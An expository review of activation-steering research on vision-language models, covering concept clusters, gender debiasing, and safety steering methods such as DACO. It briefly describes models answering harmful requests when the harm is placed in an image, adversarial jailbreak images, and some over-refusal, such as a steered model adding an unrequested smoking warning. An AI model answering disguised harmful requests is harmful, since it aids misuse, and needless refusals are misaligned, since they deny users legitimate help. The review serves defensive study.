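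To find out what a centre stands for, Khayatan and colleagues look at the images that represent its group best, presumably those nearest the centre, and at the words that go with it. The words come from the matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the centre by the same matrix gives

$$\text{words}(u_k) = \text{the highest-scoring words in } W_U u_k$$

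In LLaVA-1.5, one group for "person" has the words "player" and "tennis", and another has "winter" and "ski". The 2024 study used a different model and found groups for "dog" that corresponded to hot dogs, puppies, black dogs and dogs at play.

Semi-NMF, a method that describes each activation as a sum of several concepts, keeps concepts apart better than K-means does. The 2024 study compared the methods on four of the eight words it analysed. The concepts for a given word shared 37 to 50% of their associated words under K-means and 9 to 18% under Semi-NMF. K-means assigns each activation to a single group, so it can't group a black puppy at play under both its colour and its activity. Khayatan and colleagues chose K-means because it is simple and its centres are easy to add and subtract.

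### How fine-tuning moves a concept

Khayatan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 separately on captions that mention colours (about 21,000), places (27,000) and sentiments (5,000). Then they ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same images. Write $a_m$ for the original model's activation on image $m$ and $b_m$ for the fine-tuned model's. The shift vector for concept $k$ is the average change over the images $A_k$ in its group, and adding it to the original centre gives a shifted concept:

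$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} (b_m - a_m), \qquad u_k^{s} = u_k + \alpha \Delta_k$$

Most shifted concepts shared more words with the matching fine-tuned concept than the original concepts did. Khayatan and colleagues conclude that simple vector addition can recover much of what fine-tuning changed.

A K-means centre is the average of its group's activations, so with $\alpha = 1$ the original activations cancel and the shifted concept is the average of $b_m$ over the same images. The test therefore mostly measures whether images that formed a group before fine-tuning still belong together afterwards. The cancellation also explains why Khayatan and colleagues found that a strength of 1 works best or nearly so. Measuring the shift requires fine-tuning the model first, so the method saves computation only when the vectors are reused.

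A more useful result for steering concerns how well the individual shifts agree. Khayatan and colleagues define a concept's consistency as the average cosine similarity between each image's shift and the mean shift:

$$\text{consistency}(k) = \frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{m \in A_k} \cos(b_m - a_m,\ \Delta_k)$$

The shifts (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average. For (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is only 0.32. Recovery is the relative gain in similarity to the fine-tuned concept, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.9 is a recovery of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

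Across the concepts for "dog", "person", "bus" and "car", consistency and recovery had a correlation of 0.65 after fine-tuning on colours, 0.58 on places and 0.45 on sentiments. This is partly because shifts in different directions cancel, leaving a short average that can't move the concept far. The same happens with any steering vector made by averaging differences. If those differences point in many directions, their average is a poor guide to the right shift for an individual input.

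### Coarse and fine-grained steering

For steering, Khayatan and colleagues compare two sets of examples inside one model. The coarse vector is the mean of the target set minus the mean of the source set. The fine-grained vector is one cluster centre minus another:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i \qquad\qquad s_{ij} = u_j - u_i$$

Here $b_i$ are activations from the target set, such as answers of "no", and $a_i$ are activations from the source set, such as answers of "yes". The coarse vector is mean steering without requiring paired examples. Khayatan and colleagues add either vector with a strength of 1 in their main experiments.

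Twenty clusters give 380 possible fine-grained vectors, many of which have no recognisable effect. Khayatan and colleagues therefore test the vectors and keep those that affect only a few distinct answers. One such vector changed 181 of 204 "yes" answers to "no". Another made the answers "yellow" and "orange" more common.

They steer late in the model, where activations for different answers are easier to separate linearly, and add the vector to every token, including image tokens. Steering only the generated tokens had almost no effect, but also steering the last token of the question largely fixed this. This is probably because the answers are often only one word long, and the model computes the first word from the last token of the question.

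### How targeted the steering is

Khayatan and colleagues describe this steering as targeted, meaning it changes the intended answers and mostly leaves other kinds of answer alone. They tested three coarse vectors on 5,000 questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about everyday images. The accuracy columns give percentages for three types of question. The last two columns show how the numbers of source and target answers changed.

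| Model | Steering | Yes/no | Number | Other | Source answers | Target answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | None | 90.82 | 58.47 | 71.10 | – | – |
| | Yes → no | 69.03 | 56.82 | 68.99 | −828 | +828 |
| | 1 → 3 | 90.71 | 54.52 | 71.12 | −215 | +144 |
| | White → black | 90.40 | 58.42 | 58.36 | −98 | +441 |
| Qwen2-VL | None | 95.20 | 77.31 | 74.67 | – | – |
| | Yes → no | 64.96 | 58.37 | 40.83 | −900 | +901 |
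| | 1 → 3 | 95.33 | 41.68 | 74.15 | −187 | +291 |
| | White → black | 95.28 | 76.41 | 68.27 | −92 | +176 |
| Idefics2 | None | 93.77 | 62.57 | 73.77 | – | – |
| | Yes → no | 64.96 | 61.47 | 62.24 | −906 | +907 |
| | 1 → 3 | 94.11 | 39.23 | 72.94 | −104 | +118 |
| | White → black | 93.77 | 62.82 | 64.33 | −95 | +396 |

On LLaVA-1.5, steering from "yes" to "no" lowers accuracy on the other two types of question by about two points, so the claim holds for those questions. Yes/no accuracy falls from 90.82% to 69.03%, but this is partly intended, since the steering makes the model answer "no" to some questions whose correct answer is "yes".

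But the two other models start from different accuracies and both end at exactly 64.96%. This would happen if both answered "no" to every yes/no question. VQAv2 gives credit for answers that only some annotators chose, so always answering "no" can score well above half. LLaVA-1.5 ends only four points higher. At this strength, the vector seems to replace the model's judgement of the image instead of adjusting it.

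This makes sense in LLaVA-1.5 because the vector acts at the last layer, after which the model does little except score the possible words. The vector therefore works much like a fixed bonus for "no" and a fixed penalty for "yes", whatever the picture shows.

The claim does not hold for Qwen2-VL. The same kind of vector lowered the model's accuracy on "other" questions from 74.67% to 40.83%. The number of yes/no answers rose from 1,861 to 3,034, so more than a thousand questions that called for something else got a yes or a no.

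The colour vector is also less specific than its name suggests. LLaVA-1.5 gave 98 fewer answers of "white" but 441 more of "black", so most of the new "black" answers must have replaced answers other than "white". Steering towards a whole type of answer can have even stranger effects. In one published example, the model originally says that a motorcycle is leaning "left", but answers "4500" after being steered towards numbers.

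### From "man" to "person"

For gender debiasing, Khayatan and colleagues collect a set of captions with a gendered word ("man", "woman", "boy", "girl", "gentleman", "lady", "male" or "female") and a set with a neutral word ("person", "individual", "child", "kid", "children", "youth", "adult" or "human"). They split each set into five clusters and pair each gendered cluster with the neutral cluster that has the highest cosine similarity to it.

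In one of the paper's examples, steering changes a caption about a man riding a dirt bike on a beach to "a person riding a dirt bike on a beach". Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the first number in an activation measures how strongly gendered the word is, and the second is positive for adults and negative for children. The cluster centres are (4, 3) for "man", (4, −3) for "boy", (1, 3) for "person" and (1, −3) for "child". The "man" centre has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with "person" and −0.32 with "child", so the fine-grained vector is the "person" centre minus the "man" centre, or (1, 3) − (4, 3) = (−3, 0).

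The coarse vector depends on the mix of captions in each set. If the gendered set has three men for every boy, its mean is (4, 1.5). If the neutral set has three children for every adult, its mean is (1, −1.5). The coarse vector is then (−3, −3), which removes gender but also makes the subject younger. A similar shift could happen with the real lists, because half of the neutral words refer to young people and only two of the eight gendered words do.

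Now let the activation for the dirt-bike rider be (5, 4). Suppose that for an activation $(x, y)$ the model scores "man" as $2x + y$, "person" as $3y$ and "child" as $-3y$, and writes the word with the highest score.

| Steering | Activation | "man" | "person" | "child" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | 14 | 12 | −12 |
| Coarse | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 | −3 |
| Fine-grained | (2, 4) | 8 | 12 | −12 |

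Only the fine-grained vector produces "person". The rider's activation is the "man" centre plus a remainder of (1, 1) specific to this picture. Fine-grained steering replaces the "man" centre with the "person" centre and keeps the remainder, which in principle should preserve the rest of the caption.

### Debiasing results

Khayatan and colleagues counted how many gendered captions became neutral on images from COCO.

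| Model | Gendered captions | Made neutral, coarse | Made neutral, fine-grained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 794 | 232 (29%) | 632 (80%) |
| Idefics2 | 815 | 237 (29%) | 315 (39%) |
| Qwen2-VL | 926 | 134 (14%) | 300 (32%) |

Fine-grained steering did better on every model, by 50 points on LLaVA-1.5 but only 10 on Idefics2. About two thirds of Qwen2-VL's gendered captions stayed gendered.

Coarse and fine-grained steering may also differ in more than the choice of vector. Khayatan and colleagues choose the fine-grained vector according to the category of the word the model is generating, so that only gendered words change. The formula for coarse steering has no such condition. Testing a coarse vector with the same condition would show how much of the fine-grained version's advantage comes from the clusters.

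The captions also lose other details. In the three examples of fine-grained steering that Khayatan and colleagues print, a man in a red jacket becomes a skier, a boy in pyjamas becomes a child, and a woman in a white and blue shirt becomes a tennis player, with no mention of the clothing. Three examples are weak evidence, but the debiasing count would not detect this kind of loss.

### What the count leaves out

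A program that replaced "man" with "person" after the model had finished writing would make every caption neutral by this count and keep the red jacket. Khayatan and colleagues argue that such a fixed substitution ignores context, whereas steering can find a more fitting word, such as "skier". *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time with Non-Contrastive Visual Attribute Steering* (2024) gives a better reason for not relying on word lists, which is that some words have several meanings. For example, "black" and "white" can describe a person's perceived race or the color of a jacket. Substitution would still have been a useful baseline for the gendered words tested here.

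More importantly, the count treats every gendered word as bias. If a photograph clearly shows a woman, "a woman talking on her phone" may be the more accurate caption, and someone who can't see the picture may want to know. Khayatan and colleagues built the steering vectors from examples of this kind, requiring a gendered word in both the human caption and the model's. The result shows that steering can remove gendered words, but not how many of them were guesses.

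Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, measured the two cases separately. They used COCO images that annotators had labelled either as showing a person of clear gender or as too ambiguous to tell, for example because the person has their back to the camera. They take 5,000 pairs of synthetic images that differ in gender, subtract the activations, and find the main directions $U$ in which the differences vary. Then they remove those directions by projection:

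$$h \leftarrow (I - U U^{\top})\, h$$

In the full method, this happens only if the activation has a weak gender component. A strong component suggests that the gender is visible, so the method leaves the activation unchanged. The table shows the percentage of captions with a gendered word. Ideally, this percentage would fall for unclear images and stay the same for clear ones.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear |
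|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 36.2 | 80.3 | 15.9 | 72.6 |
| Instruction not to guess | 21.8 | 61.8 | 8.3 | 48.9 |
| Projection on every image | 20.3 | 61.9 | 11.3 | 55.5 |
| Projection only if the component is weak | 23.0 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 |

Applying the projection to every image removes more gendered words from captions when the person's gender is clear than when it is not. COCO also has about three times as many clear images as unclear ones, so on LLaVA-1.5 the 18-point drop for clear images amounts to nearly 1,000 captions in the test set, compared with roughly 270 for the 16-point drop on unclear images. All of these captions would be successes in a count like the one Khayatan and colleagues use.

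The selective version does better, but it still removes gendered words from about 620 clear captions and 225 unclear ones. On LLaVA-1.5, a plain instruction not to guess does almost exactly as well as projection on every image. Debiasing papers therefore need to compare steering with prompting, but Khayatan and colleagues do not report such a comparison for their captions.

Bias also occurs in answers with no gendered words at all. A user might ask which of two people in a room is the doctor, and the model might pick the man every time by saying "the one on the left". Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, measure this by occupation. For each occupation $o$, they subtract the rate of answers that go against a gender stereotype from the rate of answers that follow it, and then average the absolute values:

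$$\Delta(o) = P(\text{follows}) - P(\text{goes against}), \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{o \in O} |\Delta(o)|$$

The absolute values matter because gaps in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. Suppose steering changes the gap from 0.3 to 0.5 for doctors and from 0.1 to −0.5 for nurses. The plain average falls from 0.2 to 0, which looks like perfect fairness, but the bias score rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that existing steering methods often lower the overall gap while making the bias within occupations worse. Their own method uses reinforcement learning to find the intervention, with a reward for making the two kinds of answer equally common in each occupation.

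Steering may not be the best tool for this broader kind of bias. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* examines which personality traits, skills and occupations 22 open models associate with men and women. In its tests, fine-tuning gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving ability. A newer steering method, *GGSS* (2026), rotates image-token activations without changing their length and uses a gate to concentrate on tokens with a strong demographic signal. It had the lowest average bias of eleven methods on all four models tested, and accuracy on MMStar, a general benchmark, stayed within 0.6 points of the unsteered score.

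### A safety vector from text and images

The safety experiment uses a weakness in Qwen2-VL, which often refuses a harmful request in text but answers the same request when the harmful part is in an image. Khayatan and colleagues used 733 requests from seven categories of MM-SafetyBench, including fraud, malware and hate speech. Each request has one version where the image contains a picture and printed words that describe the harmful activity, and another where the text states the activity and the image is blank.

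| Model | Answered, harmful image | Answered, text with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 700 | 668 |
| Qwen2-VL | 358 | 105 |
| Idefics2 | 732 | 727 |

The safety vector is a coarse one, the average activation for text requests that Qwen2-VL refused minus the average for image requests that it answered. When Khayatan and colleagues added it at layer 19 with a strength of 1, the number of harmful requests the model answered fell from 45 to 5 out of 100. These requests were probably not used to compute the vector, because the seven categories contain 833 in total.

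A drop of that size can't be chance, but it is less clear what the vector contains. The two averages differ in whether the model refused, whether there was a real picture, and whether the text stated the harmful activity. Part of the vector may therefore represent a blank image, and a model that attended less to the image would also miss the harmful words printed in it. Qwen2-VL refused 375 of the requests with harmful images and answered 358, so subtracting the averages of those two groups would have been a cleaner comparison, with the format kept the same.

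Khayatan and colleagues checked for needless refusals by asking how to prevent the activity in the image. Qwen2-VL went from answering all 100 of these questions to answering 97, and on inspection the three supposed refusals turned out to be useful answers. This is encouraging, but the test is narrow, and they report no score on a general benchmark such as MM-Vet, where other steering methods have shown their largest losses.

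The three false alarms came from the scoring method, which treats a reply as a refusal if it contains certain phrases. The list includes "I'm sorry", but also "not acceptable", "legal ways" and "positivity". A reply could count as safe if it gave harmful instructions and added that the activity is unethical. Using a language model as the judge might have given a figure other than 5.

The method also needs a model that already refuses harmful text. LLaVA-1.5 refused only 65 of the 733 text requests and Idefics2 only 6, so there were few refusals to copy. Khayatan and colleagues report steered safety results only for Qwen2-VL.

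### One vector for each concept

Fine-grained steering differs from the methods that add one direction to every input. If the current activation belongs to cluster $i$, and $t(i)$ is the neutral cluster paired with it, the rule is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(u_{t(i)} - u_i)$$

The vector now depends on the input, because all images in a cluster get the same vector, and a man on a ski slope and a boy with a video game can fall into different clusters. But the debiasing experiment has only five possible vectors for each model, so images that differ in other ways can still get the same one.

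Someone also has to decide in advance which concept should replace which. This is fairly easy for "man", because there is a suitable neutral concept close to it. It is much harder for "yes", because the right answer depends on the picture. The VQAv2 results show the effect of applying the same vector regardless of the picture.

The same problem arises for safety, as it does with ASTRA and AutoSteer. Khayatan and colleagues chose the seven categories because refusing is always a safe response to them, and left out others, such as requests for health advice. In *Learning to Steer*, Parekh and colleagues call the approach in this section concept-level steering and go further by computing a vector from the individual image and question.

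## Concept vectors from text alone and from a large dictionary

Khayatan and colleagues find their concepts by running K-means on a multimodal model's activations for a large collection of images. The images may not be necessary, because many multimodal models were built from text-only language models, and a vector for "counting" or "position" can be computed from the text-only model. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on PaliGemma2-3B, PaliGemma2-10B and Idefics3-8B, which were built on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

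In their first demonstration, they gave PaliGemma2-10B a plain yellow-orange picture and added a vector for "red" from the text-only Gemma to the image tokens at layer 20. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. Steering a green picture towards blue passed through teal, and steering a purple one towards red passed through pink. The vector therefore seems to combine with the colour information from the image, since just making the word "red" more likely would not obviously produce "pink" along the way.

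### Three ways to build a vector from sentences

Gan and colleagues built vectors for four concepts: spatial relations, counting, attributes and entities. For each they wrote 20 short sentences and marked one anchor word, such as "on" in "The cat is on the table" or "three" in "There are three apples in the basket". The mean-shift vector is the average activation of the anchor words minus the average activation of other words from the same sentences:

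$$m = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} h(w_j) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} h(t)$$

Here $w_j$ is the anchor word of sentence $j$, $K$ is 20, and $S$ is the set of other words. Averaging over "on", "under" and the other anchor words should cancel the particular relations and leave what they have in common. At best, the resulting vector makes the model give more weight to position, but it can't supply a specific fact, such as that the cup is on the left. It probably also contains some grammar, since the anchors for spatial relations are mostly prepositions and the words in $S$ mostly aren't.

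The second method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild an activation from a long list of learned directions while using only a few of them at a time:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty that keeps most of the coefficients $f_i(x)$ at zero. Many of the directions $d_i$ then correspond to a recognisable concept, such as numbers or colours, and can serve as steering vectors. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) adds one such direction to the residual stream.

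Training these autoencoders takes a lot of computation. The public set for Gemma 2 took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, according to Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. Reusing the text versions avoids this training. Gan and colleagues found the directions most active on the anchor words, had another language model discard irrelevant ones, and averaged the rest. Fewer than ten of the 16,000 or 32,000 directions at a layer were associated with each concept.

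The third method is a linear probe that separates anchor words from other words. With only 20 anchors and thousands of numbers per activation, almost any split would fit, so the method first reduces the activations to ten dimensions by principal component analysis. The probe's weights, converted back to the original number of dimensions, give the steering vector.

### Gains on spatial relations and counting

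The main test uses CV-Bench, a set of questions about images. For each task, Gan and colleagues used 500 to 600 questions to choose the layer and strength, then tested on another 150. They also used training questions to choose the best of 30 prompts. The table shows accuracy in percent, with vectors added to either the question's tokens or the image's.

| Task | Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Autoencoder, question | Probe, question | Mean shift, question | Mean shift, image |
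|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | PaliGemma2-3B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 |
| Relations | PaliGemma2-10B | 79.3 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 77.3 | 83.3 | 78.7 |
| Relations | Idefics3-8B | 73.3 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-3B | 59.3 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Counting | PaliGemma2-10B | 63.3 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Counting | Idefics3-8B | 59.3 | 59.3 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

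One question is worth 0.7 points, so the largest gain on relations is 11 questions and the largest mean-shift gain on counting is four. The improvement on relations appears in all three models and is probably real. The counting results could easily be noise. (The abstract credits mean shift with a counting gain of 3.3 points, but in the results that figure belongs to the autoencoder, with both kinds of token steered.)

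Mean shift raised accuracy on relations by an average of 6.0 points when applied to the question and 1.8 points when applied to the image. The larger gain came from adding a text vector to text tokens, which is less surprising than a text vector working on image tokens.

Gan and colleagues next applied the layers and strengths chosen on CV-Bench to five other datasets. They used 25 or 50 questions from each dataset to choose which tokens to steer. The figures are changes in accuracy, in points, averaged over the three models.

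| Dataset | Task | Prompt | Autoencoder | Probe | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Relations | +0.2 | +7.5 | +6.3 | +6.3 |
| What'sUp-B | Relations | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| BLINK | Locating objects | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting | +2.7 | +16.9 | +9.9 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting | +0.9 | +1.9 | +1.5 | +4.3 |

Mean shift beats prompting on every dataset, though CLEVR accounts for much of its overall average. On CLEVR, it raised Idefics3's score from 59.8% to 94.0%. This gain is far beyond chance, but without steering the model scored 66.5% on Super-CLEVR, which is supposed to be harder. Something other than poor counting, such as trouble with the image or question style, may have lowered its unsteered CLEVR score.

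Mean shift lowered accuracy by 0.3 points in two of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, and the probe lowered PaliGemma2-3B's accuracy by 3.1 points on What'sUp-B. The side effects on unrelated tasks are less clear. Gan and colleagues applied each concept's vector to the other concepts' tasks and found that the attribute vector also improved answers about relations. But they chose a new layer and strength for each combination, so the experiment doesn't show how a vector tuned for counting affects other tasks. The improvement on relations also makes it unclear how specific the vectors are. A random vector of the same length, tuned in the same way, would have been a useful comparison.

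### Why a vector from text can act on an image

The multimodal model inherits its language model's weights, and the later layers still turn activations into words. If training on images changes those layers only moderately, directions that affected the language model's output should still affect the multimodal model's output, even if text and images produce different vectors.

In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared vectors built from stories with vectors built from pictures, for six emotions in three multimodal models of about 8 billion parameters. Text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. Yet both kinds, when added to the image tokens of photographs of faces, made the model more likely to name the intended emotion, by similar amounts.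 Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

A cosine similarity of 0.25 is much higher than the roughly 0.02 typical of two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions. Suppose the text vector is (0.5, 0.87, 0) and the image vector is (0.5, 0, 0.87), which gives a similarity of 0.25. If only the first number affects which emotion the model names, the two vectors work equally well, and the other numbers reflect only the stories or photographs the vectors came from. This is one possible explanation, and Xing and colleagues offer a related one, that the six emotions keep similar relations to each other in both sets.

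The transfer may depend on the model. Kravets and colleagues ran text-trained autoencoders on image tokens, in models where only the connector had been trained. The image tokens came to resemble text in later layers of Gemma, but not in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the connector's training objective fixed this, and it tripled how often the most active concepts matched something in the picture. Kravets and colleagues could then remove or replace single objects by editing a few patches. The image encoder also matters. With DINOv2, the patch that most activated a concept lay on the right object 93% of the time, compared with 20% for CLIP, which is trained to match whole images with captions.

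### Ordinary pictures and altered ones

Refusal vectors from text did much worse against the altered images in the ASTRA experiments. The images affect the model differently in the two tasks. A photograph of a cup beside a bowl produces familiar activations, and the vector only has to make the model use information it already has. In an altered image, an optimiser has searched for pixels that make the model comply. The resulting change in activations may not lie along a direction found in ordinary text, and an attacker can exploit whatever the vector leaves out.

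The standard of success also differs, because an improvement of six percentage points is a good result for accuracy on spatial relations but nearly useless for a defence against attacks.

MARS made text directions work on openly harmful images, so safety alone doesn't explain the failure. With the same method, D'Incà and colleagues raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe videos from 28.8% to 88.2% without using any video to build the vector. The transfer is uneven even with this method, since InternVL 3.5's rate rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

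### DACO: a dictionary of 15,000 concepts

Four hand-picked concepts are enough for a benchmark with four kinds of question, but harmful requests are more varied. *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a dictionary of 15,661 concepts. Its method, DACO, represents each activation as a combination of a few dictionary entries, then removes from the activation the entries marked as undesirable.

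The concepts are nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English. For each noun, Luo and colleagues search about three million captioned images for the 50 best-matching pairs of image and caption. They rank pairs by the product of two CLIP scores, one for how well the noun matches the caption and one for how well it matches the image. This favors pairs where both parts match, since scores of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same average as 0.9 and 0.1 but a product of 0.25 instead of 0.09. The vector $d_i$ for concept $i$ is the mean difference between these 50 pairs and another 50 from the bottom quarter of the ranking, taken at the last input token. A larger multimodal model then rates each concept as desirable or undesirable for safety.

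The automatic search works better for concrete objects than for abstract ideas. The examples it finds for "sushi" are pictures of sushi, but one caption it finds for "refusal" is "I am currently not speaking to you", which expresses a refusal to talk to someone rather than the kind of refusal a safe model should produce.

### Coefficients for one input

Luo and colleagues describe two ways of using the dictionary. The simpler one, Multimodal Oblique Projection (MOP), needs no training. It looks for coefficients $c$ that rebuild the current activation $z$ from the concept vectors, stacked as the columns of $D$:

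$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\ \|z - Dc\|^2 + \lambda\|c\|_1 + \tau\|c\|^2$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The $\lambda$ term pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, and the $\tau$ term discourages very large ones. A penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more vectors than an activation has numbers (3,584 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), so many different combinations would fit. MOP then subtracts the undesirable part, where $U$ is the set of undesirable concepts:

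$$z \leftarrow z - \sum_{i \in U} c_i^{*} d_i$$

An example with three concepts shows why the correction changes with the input even though the dictionary is fixed. Let "violence" be (1, 0, 0), "deception" be (0, 1, 0) and "knife" be (0.6, 0, 0.8). The first two are undesirable and "knife" is not, although it overlaps with "violence". The example ignores the penalties to keep the arithmetic simple.

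| Request | Activation | Violence | Deception | Knife | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a kitchen knife | (3, 0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 5 | (0, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) |
| Threaten someone with a knife | (7, 0, 4) | 4 | 0 | 5 | (−4, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 4) |
| Sell fake antique knives | (3, 6, 4) | 0 | 6 | 5 | (0, −6, 0) | (3, 0, 4) |

The corrections for the three requests differ in both direction and size. The first row also shows why the dictionary includes harmless entries. Its activation has a component of 3 along "violence", so a method that used only that direction would remove the component and damage an innocent request. With the dictionary, "knife" accounts for the whole activation, so nothing is removed.

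The full version of DACO replaces the search for coefficients with a sparse autoencoder, trained on the multimodal model's own activations. Its directions start out as the concept vectors and then adjust during training. One pass through the autoencoder gives the coefficients, at most 64 of which are non-zero in the version used for the main results. DACO then changes the activation as follows:

$$z \leftarrow z - \sum_{i \in U} c_i d_i + \gamma \sum_{i \in G} d_i$$

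$U$ is now the set of autoencoder directions close to the average undesirable concept vector, and $G$ is the set close to the average desirable one. DACO cancels the coefficients of the directions in $U$, adds a constant $\gamma = 0.7$ for every direction in $G$, and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. It does this at layers 15 to 19 for the first 50 tokens of the answer.

### Safety and general ability

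The table gives safety scores from Qwen3Guard, a model that judges answers, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is safer. JailBreakV-28K is a collection of jailbreak attempts. The "fixed vector" rows show the results of adding the ten most desirable concept vectors and subtracting the ten most undesirable, at the same strength for every input.

| Model | Steering | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreakV-28K | MMMU accuracy |
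|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 65.2 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
| | Fixed vector | 73.5 | 67.5 | 44.1 |
| | MOP | 84.0 | 75.2 | 49.6 |
| | DACO | 98.4 | 84.1 | 52.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 66.9 | 20.3 | 34.6 |
| | Fixed vector | 98.8 | 55.9 | 29.2 |
| | MOP | 95.4 | 69.0 | 32.6 |
| | DACO | 99.5 | 80.3 | 33.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | None | 71.9 | 64.9 | 66.3 |
| | Fixed vector | 92.9 | 84.7 | 53.2 |
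| | MOP | 98.3 | 92.6 | 59.5 |
| | DACO | 98.7 | 97.0 | 62.0 |

DACO gives the safest answers in every column and loses less general ability than the other two steering methods. Its accuracy on MMMU is still 1.5 to 4.3 points below the base model's, although Luo and colleagues say that the two match. On Qwen2.5-VL, the MM-Vet score also falls, from 68.1 to 65.0.

DACO increased needless refusals only slightly. On MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with alarming details, Qwen2.5-VL refused 9% without DACO, 11% with it, and 22% with a safety prompt. Refusal rates don't measure milder interference, though. When the steered model was given a beach picture with cigarettes in it and asked for a travel brochure, it warned about smoking before writing the brochure. Generating each token took about 15% longer with DACO and 49% longer with MOP.

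The safety scores depend heavily on the judge. For unsteered answers to health questions in MM-SafetyBench, the average score was 0.44 with one judge and 0.93 with Qwen3Guard. DACO scores well with both, so the ranking of methods is more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

DACO still helps when its dictionary is built from text alone, but less than when it is built from captioned images. With the other judge, Qwen2.5-VL scored 56.4 on JailBreakV without steering, 84.8 with text-only examples and 90.3 with captioned images. Text-only examples therefore gave more than four fifths of the improvement achieved with captioned images, which fits the results of Gan and colleagues on visual questions.

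### How much of the correction depends on the input

The evidence doesn't establish that DACO's results come from choosing a separate correction for each input. Although the method was designed to avoid fixed steering vectors, its term $\gamma \sum_{i \in G} d_i$ is one, because it is the same for every request, whatever the coefficients are. Luo and colleagues varied $\gamma$ from 0.3 to 0.9 and found that larger values made answers safer but lowered MMMU accuracy. Setting $\gamma$ to zero would have shown how much the removal step achieves alone.

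The removal step may also vary less between inputs than the toy example suggests. A direction enters $U$ only if its cosine distance from the average undesirable concept is at most 0.11. If cosine distance here means 1 minus cosine similarity, every removed direction lies within about 27 degrees of that average. Corrections for different inputs can then differ a lot in size but not much in direction.

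A comparison with the safety vector of Khayatan and colleagues also suggests that contrast data resembling the test can matter as much as thousands of concepts. Luo and colleagues adapted the vector to Qwen2.5-VL using held-out MM-SafetyBench requests. It scored 90.9 on MM-SafetyBench and 77.2 on JailBreakV, both better than MOP's scores, even though it is the same for every input and MOP computes new coefficients for each one. Its MMMU accuracy was slightly lower than MOP's, at 48.8%.

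The concept names also make the coefficients look easier to interpret than they are. For a request to hack a computer, the most active entries include "computer system" and "aggressiveness", but also "promptness" and "number". For a request to set up a timeshare scam, they include "criminal record", "quotation" and "capitalization". Each entry is named after the nearest concept vector, but training may have moved its direction away from that concept.

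Even with perfect coefficients, DACO would apply the same labels to every input. If "violence" is labeled undesirable, DACO reduces it both in a threat and in a question about a battlefield photograph, even though a correct answer to that question has to mention violence.

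## What a fixed prompt pair cannot capture

A safe answer can take different forms depending on the request. In an example from Parekh and colleagues, a model should refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but should help a user who asks how to save on taxes and at some point suggest seeing a financial expert. A steering vector built from one fixed pair of prompts captures only one of these forms. If the pair contrasts a refusal with a compliant answer, applying the vector to the tax question pushes the model towards treating taxes as dangerous.

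People may disagree about which questions deserve a referral, and Parekh and colleagues call their own choice a subjective opinion. But their argument depends only on the desired behaviour varying from one request to another.

### One contrast pair for each input

Their experiment, prompt-to-steer (P2S), gives each input its own contrast pair. For an image $I$ and a question $T$, together called $X$, it appends two different beginnings of an answer:

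$$X^{+} = (I,\ T \,\|\, T_X^{+}), \qquad X^{-} = (I,\ T \,\|\, T_X^{-})$$

$$z_X = h(X^{+}) - h(X^{-}), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha z_X$$

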